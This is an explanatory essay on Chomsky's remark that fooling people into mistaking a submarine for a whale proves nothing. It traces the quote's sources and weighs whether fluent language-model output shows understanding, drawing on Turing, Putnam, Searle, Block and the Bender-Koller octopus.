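# Chomsky's submarine and whale: does fluent output show that a machine understands language?

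## What did Chomsky say about submarines and whales?

The American linguist Noam Chomsky wrote about what a successful imitation proves: "Fooling people into mistaking a submarine for a whale doesn't show that submarines really ...". The submarine stands for a machine, the whale for a human being, and swimming for whatever the machine may or may not be doing, such as thinking, playing chess or understanding Chinese.

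People now apply the image to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, repeatedly asserted that these programs understand meaning. In response, Jelinek's *Hinton versus Chomsky* returned to Chomsky's critique under the heading "Can Submarines Swim?" A common form of the argument is that just as a submarine can pass for a whale without swimming, a machine can produce millions of grammatical sentences without understanding language. That version uses only the part of Chomsky's sentence before the semicolon. In the rest of the sentence, Chomsky also refused to call the imitation a failed proof that submarines swim, because he thought whether they "swim" is a decision about how to use a word.

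### Where the sentence comes from

The English wording above comes from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. On 27 May, EdiX (2011) started a thread there named after *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, an essay in which the computer scientist Peter Norvig defends statistical models of language against Chomsky's criticism. A commenter in the thread, brockf, quoted both clauses of the submarine sentence but named no book and remembered it only from "another article on HN a while back".

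The sentence comes from "Language and Thought: Some Reflections on Venerable Themes", the first chapter of *Powers and Prospects* (1996). That chapter is included in *Studii za ezika* (2012), a collection of Chomsky's essays translated into Bulgarian by Iliana Krapova. The translation has both clauses in the order brockf gave them, and Chomsky immediately adds that in this case there is no fact to establish and no meaningful question to answer. This confirms what Chomsky meant but not his exact English words, for which the source is still brockf's comment. The quotation site Quotewise has the English of the lines just before the remark, where Chomsky compares asking whether a computer is playing chess or translating Chinese with asking "whether robots can murder or airplanes can fly".

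Digital Interface's *Fair play for machines* (2013), a blog post about Chomsky's reading of Alan Turing, passes on a reference that could send readers to the wrong chapter for the sentence. The reference is to page 37 onward, which is in the book's second chapter, "Language and Nature", but the chapter with the submarine ends on page 30.

### The trick Chomsky had in mind

Chomsky was writing about a test that Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed in 1950. Turing's paper opened with the question of whether machines can think, then replaced it with a party game called the imitation game. In the game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman without seeing or hearing them, and has to work out from their answers which is the woman. The man tries to pass for her, while she tries to help the interrogator. Turing writes, in the text reproduced in MIT's *24.09x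 Minds and Machines* (2015), that her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but that protesting "I am the woman, don't listen to him!" won't help, because the man can write the same thing. The man wins if the interrogator takes him for the woman, as Rapaport (2006) explains in *Turing Test*.

Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. The machine therefore has to fool the interrogator only about as often as a man pretending to be a woman would. Most later versions, usually called the "Turing test", drop the contest between the sexes. A judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Text hides the machine's appearance and voice, and Digital Interface takes this to be the purpose of the arrangement. A judge who could see a computer would hold its looks against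 it, and Turing wanted the machine to be judged fairly.

Chomsky describes the test even more loosely, as a family of set-ups based on Turing's. Someone programs a computer to play chess or answer in Chinese, and a jury watches the performance. If the jury believes a human produced it, supporters of the test say they have shown empirically that the computer plays chess or understands Chinese. Critics say the result cannot show this. Chomsky sided with neither group, so his sentence has two clauses. He aimed the clause about not showing that submarines swim at the supporters, and the odd-sounding one about not failing to show it at the critics. A writer who quotes the remark only to side with the critics leaves out the second clause.

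### Dijkstra's submarine, and other short versions

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said something so similar to Chomsky's remark that people dispute who had the idea. He wrote that "the question of whether computers can think is like the question of whether submarines ...". Shortly after Dijkstra's death, palma (2002), in *on subs and witticism*, suggested to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics that the idea was really Chomsky's. Fifteen years later, a member of a Python programming list guessed that Chomsky had borrowed it from Dijkstra, and linked to Dijkstra's note EWD898. Dijkstra wrote that note in 1984, twelve years before *Powers and Prospects*, so his version has the earlier date in print. But neither correspondent gave any evidence that one man took the image from the other, and both could easily have thought of it independently.

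Mody (2017), in *Reading the documentation*, correctly answered the Python programmer that Dijkstra's and Chomsky's sayings are very different. Chomsky asks what follows when an audience has been fooled, while Dijkstra compares two questions and describes no one being fooled. Somebody who has read a page of flawless prose from a chatbot is in the position of Chomsky's audience. Dijkstra's saying may persuade that reader to stop asking whether the chatbot thinks, but it doesn't address how strong the prose is as evidence that the chatbot understands language.

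Chomsky has a shorter version, which also has no whale and is an observation about how people use language. A few lines after the remark, he compares "aeroplanes flying" with "submarines swimming". People readily say that aeroplanes fly but are reluctant to say that submarines swim, at least in English. Mody, who got the idea from a talk by Chomsky, gave the same pair to the Python programmers as a puzzle, asking whether "Aeroplanes fly" and "Submarines swim" are equally acceptable.

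A looser paraphrase is less faithful to the original. According to a passage from *Smithsonian Magazine* that opens Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine*, Chomsky's point was that people who build an underwater machine do not require it to swim, and that a submarine is no less of an achievement because it cannot do the backstroke. Nintil disagrees with this defence of engineers, and reports that people use such sayings to argue that the Turing test is enough and that nobody need ask what the apparatus is really doing. Some people therefore cite the submarine to show that passing for human proves nothing about understanding, and others to show that passing for human is all anyone should ask for, but the sentence with the whale in it supports neither claim.

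### "Millions of grammatical utterances"

The phrase about millions of sentences that often accompanies Chomsky's remark comes from brockf, who quoted the remark in EdiX's thread. In the next sentence, brockf explained that a computer might produce "millions of grammatical utterances", but building it would still do "little to show that we understand language systems". This was an objection to the idea that the statistics of speech and writing could explain "the cognitive systems used in acquiring and using language". The complaint was that people don't learn how language works by building such a computer, and brockf did not address whether the computer itself understands anything.

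brockf also did not rule out that a computer could teach people something about language. If one could learn, as humans do, to produce an endless supply of new and meaningful utterances that fit their context, that would be "a different story", though brockf expected this to take a lot more than statistical learning. Neither Chomsky nor brockf wrote that a machine which produces millions of good sentences does not understand them, although the gloss and the quotation, read together quickly, could seem to make that claim.

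A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence. For "the dog ate my homework", the model multiplies the probability of "the" as the first word by the probability of "dog" after "the", then by the probability of "ate" after "the dog", and so on. To write, the program picks one of the likelier continuations, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text.

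The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next word of a real text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that word more likely. The procedure repeats this an enormous number of times. Companies that make chatbots then train the model further on sample conversations and on judgements of which answers are better, but the model still writes piece by piece.

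Another commenter in EdiX's thread illustrated what good prediction requires by comparing "My washing machine ate my homework" with "My legally ate my homework". A model that only counted word sequences in its training text might have seen neither sentence and so rate them equally. To prefer the first, it needs something that functions like knowledge that a noun belongs after "my", and perhaps also something about which things can destroy paper. Programmers do not write those rules into a modern language model. Whatever fills that role develops during training, among billions of numbers, and the people who built the model may not know what it is. They can therefore build a system with fluent output, text that reads as grammatical and appropriate, without being able to explain how it gets its grammar right.

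### Two meanings of "understand"

That possibility raises two separate questions, because "understand" can refer to the machine or to the people studying it. The first is whether the system understands the language it produces (machine understanding). The second is whether people learn how language works by building or studying the system (scientific understanding). A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. Parents raise children who understand English perfectly well, but most of those parents could not state a rule of English syntax beyond what they remember from school. Similarly, a model can teach its builders a good deal about an ability that nobody supposes it has.

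Chomsky's example of such a model is a mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century French inventor, built out of clockwork. On Chomsky's account, Vaucanson meant it as a way to state and check a theory of how real ducks digest food, not to persuade the public that it was a duck or to decide whether machines can digest. Chomsky regarded this as ordinary scientific simulation, and he saw the same aim in some computer work of his own time: David Marr's theory of vision, Robert Berwick's programs for analysing sentences, and robotics research into how a person reaches for a cup.

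Chomsky contrasts the duck with a bulldozer. He sees nothing wrong with building bulldozers, industrial robots or expert systems, which are programs designed to reproduce a specialist's decisions. But nobody would learn anything about human muscles from onlookers mistaking a bulldozer's work for a man's. In his view, a chess program that beats a grandmaster is about as interesting to science as a bulldozer that wins the Olympic weightlifting. This passage comes shortly after the submarine and is by far the closest in the chapter to brockf's gloss. brockf reported a view about scientific understanding that Chomsky did hold, but attached it to the submarine sentence, which is about whether a successful deception can settle whether a machine thinks, plays chess or understands Chinese.

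### Competence and performance

Chomsky's low opinion of matching output comes at least partly from his linguistics. In the same chapter, he describes how, from the 1950s, he and others turned from studying behaviour and its products to studying the states of mind behind them. Recordings and texts, previously the thing to explain, became data with no better standing than measurements of the brain's electrical activity. Chomsky calls a speaker's knowledge of a language "competence" and the speaker's actual use of it on particular occasions, including slips and muddles, "performance".

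English speakers show competence when they understand "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill". The sentence means that John refuses to talk to Bill. Without "Bill", it means that John is too stubborn for other people to talk to him, so removing one word changes who would do the talking. Speakers get this right without being aware of any rule, and Chomsky argues that nobody taught it to them.

Performance can fall short of what a speaker knows. Chomsky points to the trouble people have with "miss", "doubt" and "unless", words whose meanings include a negative. Someone who had hoped to see a friend last summer, but didn't, may hesitate between "I missed seeing you" and "I missed not seeing you", and find neither right. When two aircraft almost collide, English speakers call it a "near miss", though it was nearly a hit. Chomsky attributes such confusions to the process that interprets sentences,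 not to a gap in the speaker's knowledge of English.

"Performance" also has an everyday meaning, how well a machine does its job, and Chomsky uses the word this way when he talks about the performance of a chess computer or a bulldozer. A language model's fluent output is performance in at least this sense. Whether the model also has anything like competence, a knowledge of the language from which the output comes, depends on the internal process that produces the text.

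## Does the remark deny that machines understand?

Chomsky's remark does not deny that machines understand. It is part of his argument that the question has no factual answer, so people who say no make the same mistake as people who say yes. In *Powers and Prospects*, just before the submarine sentence, he describes his chess and translation examples as "questions of decision, not fact". The decision, he adds, is whether to adopt "a certain metaphoric extension of common usage".

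The English text of the book has the submarine sentence exactly as brockf quoted it. The sentence is on page 38 of the "Classics in Politics" edition, which has different page numbers, so the reference Digital Interface passed on is correct for that edition.

### The argument in steps

Chomsky does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People use words such as "swim", "fly", "think" and "understand" in the first place of people and animals. A machine may do something similar enough that speakers stretch the word to cover it.
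2. Whether they stretch it is up to them. Two people who know everything about how a submarine moves can still disagree over whether to say that it swims, and neither is mistaken about the submarine.
3. Fooling an observer changes neither the machine nor the meaning of the word.
4. A successful deception is therefore no evidence that submarines really swim, and no evidence that they don't.
5. The same holds for a computer that a jury takes for a person who plays chess or understands Chinese.

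Most readers will grant the second step for submarines, and Chomsky counts on this ("as all agree, in this case"). For the fifth step, he says little more than "The same is true of computer programs" before turning to Turing for support. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether a chatbot understands English can accept everything he says about submarines without accepting the fifth step.

Another of Chomsky's examples makes the second step seem natural. People sometimes say that athletes fly, and he has heard that the Olympic long-jump champion goes about a tenth as far as the champion chicken. But nobody would run an experiment to find out whether the jumper had really flown.

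Thirteen years later, in *Turing on the "Imitation Game"*, Chomsky (2009) again calls it "idle" to ask whether submarines swim, and says the same of asking whether legs take walks or brains plan vacations. He writes that it would be a confusion to look for empirical evidence for or against the conclusion that "brains or machines understand English". He includes brains deliberately. In ordinary speech, people understand English, and a brain is only part of a person. If his argument showed that machines don't understand English, it would also show that brains don't.

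Chomsky repeated the comparison in 2023, this time about language models. Samuel Marusca, who hosts the Practical Wisdom podcast, read him Turing's prediction about thinking machines and asked whether the problem was one of definition. In The Singju Post's transcript, *ChatGPT, Universal Grammar and the Human Mind*, Chomsky answers, "You want to call that swimming? Okay, submarine swim." He says that asking whether next-word prediction is thinking is "the same question". He credits the point to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who said that people think, and maybe dolls and spirits. On this view, "think" is a word for what people do, and speakers may extend it to things that are sort of like people. Chomsky was not particularly impressed by John Searle's Chinese room, an argument that a computer cannot understand language, because "rooms don't think" either.

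The third step is easy to overstate, because Chomsky's conclusion covers only whether the object really swims. A sailor who mistakes a submarine for a whale has still learned that a large object is moving underwater.

### Turing and Putnam

Chomsky presents all this as Turing's own view, which is only partly right. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing observes that answering "Can machines think?" from the ordinary meanings of the words would lead to "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll". He considers that absurd and replaces the question with the imitation game. Later in the paper, he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and predicts that by the end of the century people will speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

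Turing called the question meaningless, but the explanation that it calls for a decision is Chomsky's. In 1996 Chomsky did not separate this explanation from the quotation. He was more careful in the 2009 chapter, where he noted that Turing gave no further reason for calling the question meaningless and suggested only that "perhaps he agreed with Wittgenstein".

Digital Interface accuses Chomsky of using Turing to support a pessimism about artificial intelligence that Turing did not share. According to the blog, Turing expected prejudice against machines to fade through slow social change, without anyone making a decision, until people accepted as fact that machines think. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* also treats the prediction as Turing's way of saying that computers can think. Turing's wording gives this reading some support, because he predicted a change in "general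 educated opinion" as well as in "the use of words", and an opinion, unlike a vocabulary, can be true or false. But he did not say the new opinion would be correct, and since he rejected a poll as a way to settle the question in 1950, he had little reason to think public opinion could settle it in 2000.

The word "computer" has already widened in the way Chomsky describes. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that when Turing wrote about computers in 1936, he meant people who calculate. By 1950 he was distinguishing "digital computers" from "human computers", and the word had come to name a larger class with at least two kinds in it. This was a change in usage, not a discovery that some machines had been computers all along. Rapaport thinks "fly" and "think" can widen in the same way. Or people may stop caring whether the words apply literally, as they have with smartphones,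 which nobody believes are smart. He thinks most people no longer hear "machines can think" as a contradiction in terms.

None of this proves that there is no fact about whether a machine thinks. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, complains that Turing began with an equivocation by replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether they can do what thinkers do. People can observe what a machine does, but Harnad considers thinking an internal state. He could agree with Chomsky that fooling a jury doesn't settle the question, but he would mean that the jury had failed to find the answer, whereas Chomsky means that the question has none.

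The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a fuller defence of the decision view more than thirty years before *Powers and Prospects*. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined a robot with the same psychology as a human being. It has states that play the part of beliefs, wants and sensations, and these lead to one another, and to what the robot does, just as they would in a person. Putnam worked through the standard arguments about whether such a robot is conscious and found that they did not settle the matter. He concluded that people would have to decide whether to count such robots as conscious, because no further discovery would tell them. He preferred to count them, because discriminating against a creature for having hard parts instead of soft ones seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

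Putnam's case differs from Chomsky's in a way that matters for language models. Putnam stipulates that his robot works inside the way a person does, so the relevant facts are already settled when we decide how to describe it. Chomsky's jury has only a performance to go on, as does anyone reading a chatbot's prose. They still have a good deal to find out about the machine, and choosing a word for what it does won't answer those questions.

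### A propeller is not a tail

One objection is that how a submarine moves is a fact, whatever anyone calls it. Nintil agrees that arguing about the word "swim" is pointless, but says everyone can accept that a submarine moves and has certain parts. A submarine moves by turning a propeller, while a whale beats its tail. Likewise, something definite happens inside a language model between the question and the answer, and a person can be right or wrong about what it is.

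Chomsky can accept the objection, because he doesn't use the submarine to stop anyone from looking inside the machine. His second step assumes that the two speakers already know how the submarine works, and in 2009 he called questions about the brain's computations interesting and apparently important. The objection does count against people who quote the submarine to prevent that kind of inquiry.

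Nintil's second point is that if someone's definition of thinking includes consciousness, or understanding what one is doing as opposed to parroting stored answers, the argument is about a property that the machine has, partly has, or lacks, and no longer about a word. The choice of property also changes what a test has to establish. *If I Were Judge* (Bringsjord, 2009) separates two claims that people make for the Turing test, that any computer that passes is conscious and that any computer that passes is as intelligent as a human being. A thought experiment in which a machine passes but feels nothing would refute the first claim but not the second.

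Chomsky cannot say that every question of this sort is empty, because in the Singju Post transcript he calls the causes of consciousness a hard scientific problem. The best reply on his behalf is that a person who names the property is asking a different question from the one he called meaningless. That seems right, but it makes the remark much milder than it sounds. Most people who argue about whether chatbots understand could say, if pressed, roughly what they think is present or missing, so Chomsky has given them a reason to be more exact but not a reason to stop arguing.

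### Whales used to be fish

The whale is an awkward example for Chomsky. People used to call whales fish, but naturalists reclassified them as mammals because of such facts as their having lungs and feeding their young on milk. We naturally say that people were wrong about whales and that scientists corrected them. If that is right, scientists might one day correct people about understanding too. Perhaps there is a real difference between things that understand and things that don't, as there is between mammals and fish, and language models are already on one side of it, whatever people say.

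A defender of Chomsky might cite an 1818 case in which a New York jury found that whale oil was fish oil under a state inspection law, even though a leading naturalist had testified that whales are not fish. The jurors could have reached this verdict without any false beliefs about whales' lungs or milk, because they were deciding what the word "fish" covered in that law. Chomsky says that when usage changes, speakers replace one word with another that has "somewhat different properties", and the zoologist's "fish" does look like a new word with an old spelling. The older sense survives in "shellfish" and "jellyfish", which nobody considers mistakes.

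This answer leaves out that people adopted the zoologists' word because it supports predictions. If a new species of whale is found, a zoologist can predict before dissecting it that it will have lungs. A good theory can give people a reason to draw the line in one place rather than another, so Chomsky also has to assume that no such theory of understanding exists.

He is probably right about that for the moment. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, a review of the dispute among researchers, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) acknowledge that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. But Chomsky's own account of the history includes a test that he regards as ordinary science. The followers of the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes believed that a mind can do things no mechanism can. To find out whether a creature had a mind, they proposed checking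 whether it could express and interpret new thoughts coherently and appropriately. Chomsky compares this to using litmus to test for acid. He says the project collapsed because Newton's physics undermined the Cartesian idea of a mechanism, and with it the contrast between mechanism and mind, but he never says the Cartesians were wrong to treat the presence of a mind as a question of fact.

Chomsky also told Marusca that a scientific theory of intelligence is possible, and that there would be nothing magical about running one on a computer. If somebody produces that theory, whether a given machine fits the theory will be a matter of fact. Chomsky's argument is therefore strongest while nobody has a theory of understanding, and it could stop applying once somebody does.

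### "Understands" predicts what happens next

Saying that a submarine swims doesn't change what people expect of it, because they already know that it moves under water. But a teacher who says that a pupil understands fractions expects the pupil to manage sums that were not in the lesson. Mitchell and Krakauer say that the dispute about machines has real stakes for the same reason, because it bears on how far people can trust these systems to drive cars, diagnose diseases or care for the elderly, where new situations keep turning up.

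Later in the same chapter, Chomsky considers what English speakers know about the phrase "brown house". They take it to mean that the outside is brown, and they treat boxes, igloos and mountains the same way. If he says that he painted his "spherical cube" brown, they assume he painted the outside of that too. No one has ever seen a spherical cube, so speakers are applying what they know to a case that could not have come up before. This ability is a large part of what people mean by understanding English.

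A machine can fail such an expectation. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark in which the program reads a short argument and picks the statement that fits it. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the program has to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model from Google, did almost as well as people. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the items so that these cues no longer worked, BERT fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Anyone who had said that BERT understood the arguments would have expected it to do about as well on the changed items. BERT is very weak by present standards, so this result is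 a poor guide to what current models would do, but it is a clear case of a claim about understanding that turned out to be false.

Turing seems to have used the word in this way himself. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, he compared his game to an oral examination, which he said examiners use to discover whether a candidate "really understands something" or has learnt it "parrot fashion". This wording suggests that he thought there was something to discover.

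Chomsky's best reply is that people can make all these predictions without the word "understands". "BERT will do as well when the cues are gone" is clear, testable and false. Once people know how a machine copes, they can still choose what to call it. *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (National Humanities Center, 2011) gives the example of C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*. Its reports match what it detects, and it does what it says it will do, except when it is deceiving the enemy. People who met such a robot would act on its words and would be worse off if they ignored them. Some philosophers would still hesitate to say that the robot meant what it said, because it feels nothing. They can reserve that phrase for beings with feelings, but the robot would be just as reliable.

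This reply overlooks that there are always more predictions to make, because nobody can test a machine on every possible sentence. People say "it understands" to predict new cases from the ones they have seen. They use the word before the facts are known, when Chomsky's second step does not apply. His fourth step also fails in this sense of "understands". If a machine handles a long conversation full of questions that were new to it, that is at least some evidence about how it will handle the next one.

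Fluent output may not be much evidence that a machine understands. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that a test suited to people may not suit a very large model, which can pick up correlations in text that no human would notice and may use them where a person would use a concept. They also ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts if they one day produced abilities equivalent to human understanding. By then, people who say the machine understands and people who deny it would make the same predictions, and Chomsky could fairly say that they disagreed only about which words to use.

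### A survey that split in half

Specialists disagree about how to use the word "understand". Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of active researchers in natural-language processing, the field that produced language models. Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

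The statement is about what could happen in principle, so even a researcher who thought poorly of every existing model could agree with it. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "some nontrivial sense" meant, so two researchers could expect the same behaviour from a future model and still give opposite answers, as Chomsky would predict. But they could also disagree because they expected different behaviour or had different ideas of what goes on inside the model, and the percentages don't show which reason applied. It would be more useful to ask people first to predict how a model would do on particular new tasks, and then whether the word "understand" applied to it. The answers also predate the release of ChatGPT, so they don't show how the same people would divide now.

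The arguments in the review suggest that researchers disagree both about what "understand" means and about what is in the machine. One side holds that models trained on text have learned the form of language without its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle", but on this view understanding the word means connecting it to the sensation. Nobody disputes that a program trained only on text has never felt a tickle, so whether that disqualifies it seems to be a decision about how to use the word "understand". Researchers also disagree about the machine itself, specifically whether models build anything like a person's internal picture of objects, causes and events.

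Mitchell and Krakauer also raise the possibility that it is a "category error" to talk of understanding in these systems, because the systems are not the kind of thing that can understand. This resembles Chomsky's position but is much stronger, since it implies that neither current models nor any future model of the same kind can understand. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves end by suggesting that the field may have created new modes of understanding, which would join a "larger zoo of related concepts". In Chomsky's terms, they are proposing to stretch the word "understanding".

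### Can Chomsky say that language models lack something?

Chomsky was scathing about ChatGPT in the 2023 interview. In the Singju Post transcript, he calls what it does "high-tech plagiarism" and says we learn nothing from it. He says it works "just as well for impossible systems as for possible systems", where impossible systems are languages that no human could acquire in the normal way. He also says that a child of two or three has mastered the essentials of a language from very sparse data, while these programs scan astronomical amounts of it. If there is no fact about whether the program understands, he may seem inconsistent in being so sure that it lacks what the child has.

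Chomsky can consistently treat the question of whether machines understand as a matter of words and still say how they differ from people, as long as he keeps to particular differences. Someone who refuses to say whether submarines swim can still say that they, unlike whales, have propellers. Similarly, Chomsky can compare how much data machines and people need to learn a language, and which languages they can learn. Such claims can be tested. If an experiment showed that language models find impossible languages harder than human ones, Chomsky would be wrong, and he could not reply that the disagreement was only about words. His complaint that ChatGPT teaches us nothing is about scientific understanding, and is compatible with any answer about whether the machine understands.

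Chomsky's word "plagiarism" is harder to reconcile with his submarine comparison. A plagiarist is a person who passes off somebody else's work, and Chomsky had listed murdering and acting honourably among the things that we say of people and should not expect evidence about in robots, so by his own standard he is stretching the word. If he means that the program copies stored passages, he is making a claim about its mechanism that would need to be checked. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the view that machines like ChatGPT are "far from achieving true intelligence", which is how Marusca summed up an essay that Chomsky had just published in *The New York Times*. Without an account of what true intelligence is, that view amounts to answering "no" to a question that Chomsky says has no answer. He was more consistent in the interview itself, where he dismissed all the talk about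 sentience and intelligence as "beside the point".

The submarine comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that language models do not understand. Someone making that claim could point instead to the differences between programs and children, but they would have to say which difference matters and why. The amount of data each needs is not an obvious choice, because a student who needs a hundred times as many French lessons as everyone else may still end up understanding French.

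## Can any amount of fluent output prove understanding?

Fluent output cannot prove understanding with the certainty of a mathematical proof, because different mechanisms can produce the same output. Suppose a teacher asks two pupils for seven times eight and both say 56, but only one can multiply, while the other has memorised the times table without knowing what multiplication is. The teacher can tell them apart by asking for 17 times 23, but a pupil who had memorised a big enough table would get that right too. Philosophers who doubt that conversation can reveal a mind have imagined more elaborate versions of that pupil.

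### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and follows its instructions for which characters to write and pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a native speaker. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either.

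The "systems reply" is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single cell in her brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

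Both versions of the story depend on the premise that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else there does. A defender of the systems reply can reject this premise even for the man who has memorised the book. If he is asked in Chinese about his childhood, he may write about growing up in Shanghai, even though he grew up in Ohio and doesn't know what he has written. The defender will say that the Chinese answers come from a separate set of abilities that the man operates but has no access to. This is an odd belief, but the man's sincere statement that he understands no Chinese does not refute it.

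The scale of the work also makes it hard to trust a quick judgement about the room. If choosing one word took a trillion multiplications, a man doing one every second would need more than 30,000 years to choose it, and nobody has reliable intuitions about whether such a long process could amount to understanding.

Searle also relied on a more general premise, that handling symbols by their shape is never enough to give them meaning. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calls this "an article of faith that is too woolly to argue against". That is a little unfair, since plenty of people find the premise obvious, but the Chinese room won't persuade anyone who doesn't. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as one. He held that it thinks because of its particular causal powers, which a computer doesn't acquire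 just by running the right program. If he was right, anyone who knows that a piece of Chinese came only from running a program already knows that the program didn't understand it, however good the Chinese is.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Searle didn't specify what was in the rulebook. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a mechanism so simple that hardly anyone would say it thinks. He considered every typed conversation that could fit into an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed. Block imagined a huge team of programmers picking out and recording every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would have said.

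The machine then only has to search. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and prints the next line. After each reply from the judge, it does the same with the recordings that match the whole conversation so far. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to anything the judge might type. Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

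Block starts from the premise that a machine which only repeats replies other people thought of has no intelligence of its own, however well it converses. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He expected critics to say that he was just giving "intelligent" a new meaning, which is close to what Chomsky would say. He answers with the example of a man named Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by playing Black against one and White against the other, and copying each grandmaster's moves to the other board. People who find this out stop thinking that Jones is a genius, but they haven't changed the meaning of any word, because they already accepted that a performance can mislead them about the performer.

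That seems right, and it makes Chomsky's "questions of decision, not fact" harder to accept as a general rule. Chomsky could reply that speakers have already settled how to talk about copied chess moves but have settled nothing about machines. But people draw the same distinction for a student who copies an essay or a singer who mimes to a recording, and it would be strange if they needed a new decision to draw it for a computer.

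Block does not require an intelligent machine to work like a human being. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. He concludes only that at least one way of producing good conversation is not intelligent. A critic of language models who accepts this conclusion therefore has to show that the models produce text in a way that is not intelligent, and it isn't enough to point out that they don't work like brains.

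Not everyone agrees that the table is stupid. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers how such a table might be made. If cognitive scientists one day had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure might convert it into a table that gives the same replies, much as programmers speed up software by working out answers in advance. In McDermott's view, anyone who credited the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. This makes the table harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the table thinks. Block could say that it only stores the results of an earlier, intelligent process.

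### The octopus

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) retells a thought experiment that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller designed in 2020 specifically for language models. Two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about the world the messages describe, but it learns from their patterns to predict what B will say to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It may do well for a while. But if A asks how to build a coconut catapult, or what to do about a bear that has just appeared, the octopus cannot give a convincing answer, and A may realise that someone other than B is replying.

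Bender and Koller's argument rests on their definition of meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus has only ever had access to expressions. Bender and Koller argue that something trained on expressions alone therefore cannot learn what those expressions mean.

Unlike the man in the Chinese room and the stored table, the octopus gets caught, so the story also contains a prediction that a system trained only on text will go wrong when it needs to know about something new in the world. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) agree that an octopus which had read only A's and B's messages would be stuck, but ask what would happen if it had instead tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for 20 years. People have written a great deal about bears and sticks, so it might well have a sensible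 suggestion. Language models trained on large parts of the web now answer questions like this routinely, so anyone who still uses the octopus to argue against them has to rely mainly on the definition.

Sahlgren and Carlsson reject the definition because it treats understanding as a single thing, a mistake they call the singleton fallacy. Their example is someone who struggles towards a door with a heavy load and calls out "door!" A listener might be able to use the word correctly in sentences, pick out a door from other objects, realise that the person wants help, or actually open the door. A listener can have some of these abilities without the others. One who answers "yes, it is" knows what a door is but hasn't realised that the person wants help. Defining understanding as recognising intents also leads to the strange conclusion that a scripted chatbot for booking restaurant tables, which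 can sort customers' replies into a short list of intents, understands language more fully than a model that does almost as well as people on reading comprehension.

This is a good answer to the claim that a model trained on text understands nothing at all. It is less effective against the narrower claim that such a model lacks a connection between words and things. Sahlgren and Carlsson largely concede the narrower claim, accepting that a model trained only on text could not recognise a bear. They add that a model also trained on pictures could match "door" to an image of a door, so whether a language model lacks this connection depends on its training data.

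Sugawara and Tsugita add that people can fail tests like the bear one too. Many English speakers would have no useful advice for A, but nobody would conclude that they don't understand English. A wrong answer is evidence about understanding only if the testers have said which ability they are testing and have ruled out other reasons for failing.

### How people judge each other

Turing addressed a version of this problem in 1950. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by a chance arrangement of symbols. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of constantly arguing about this, people usually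 keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

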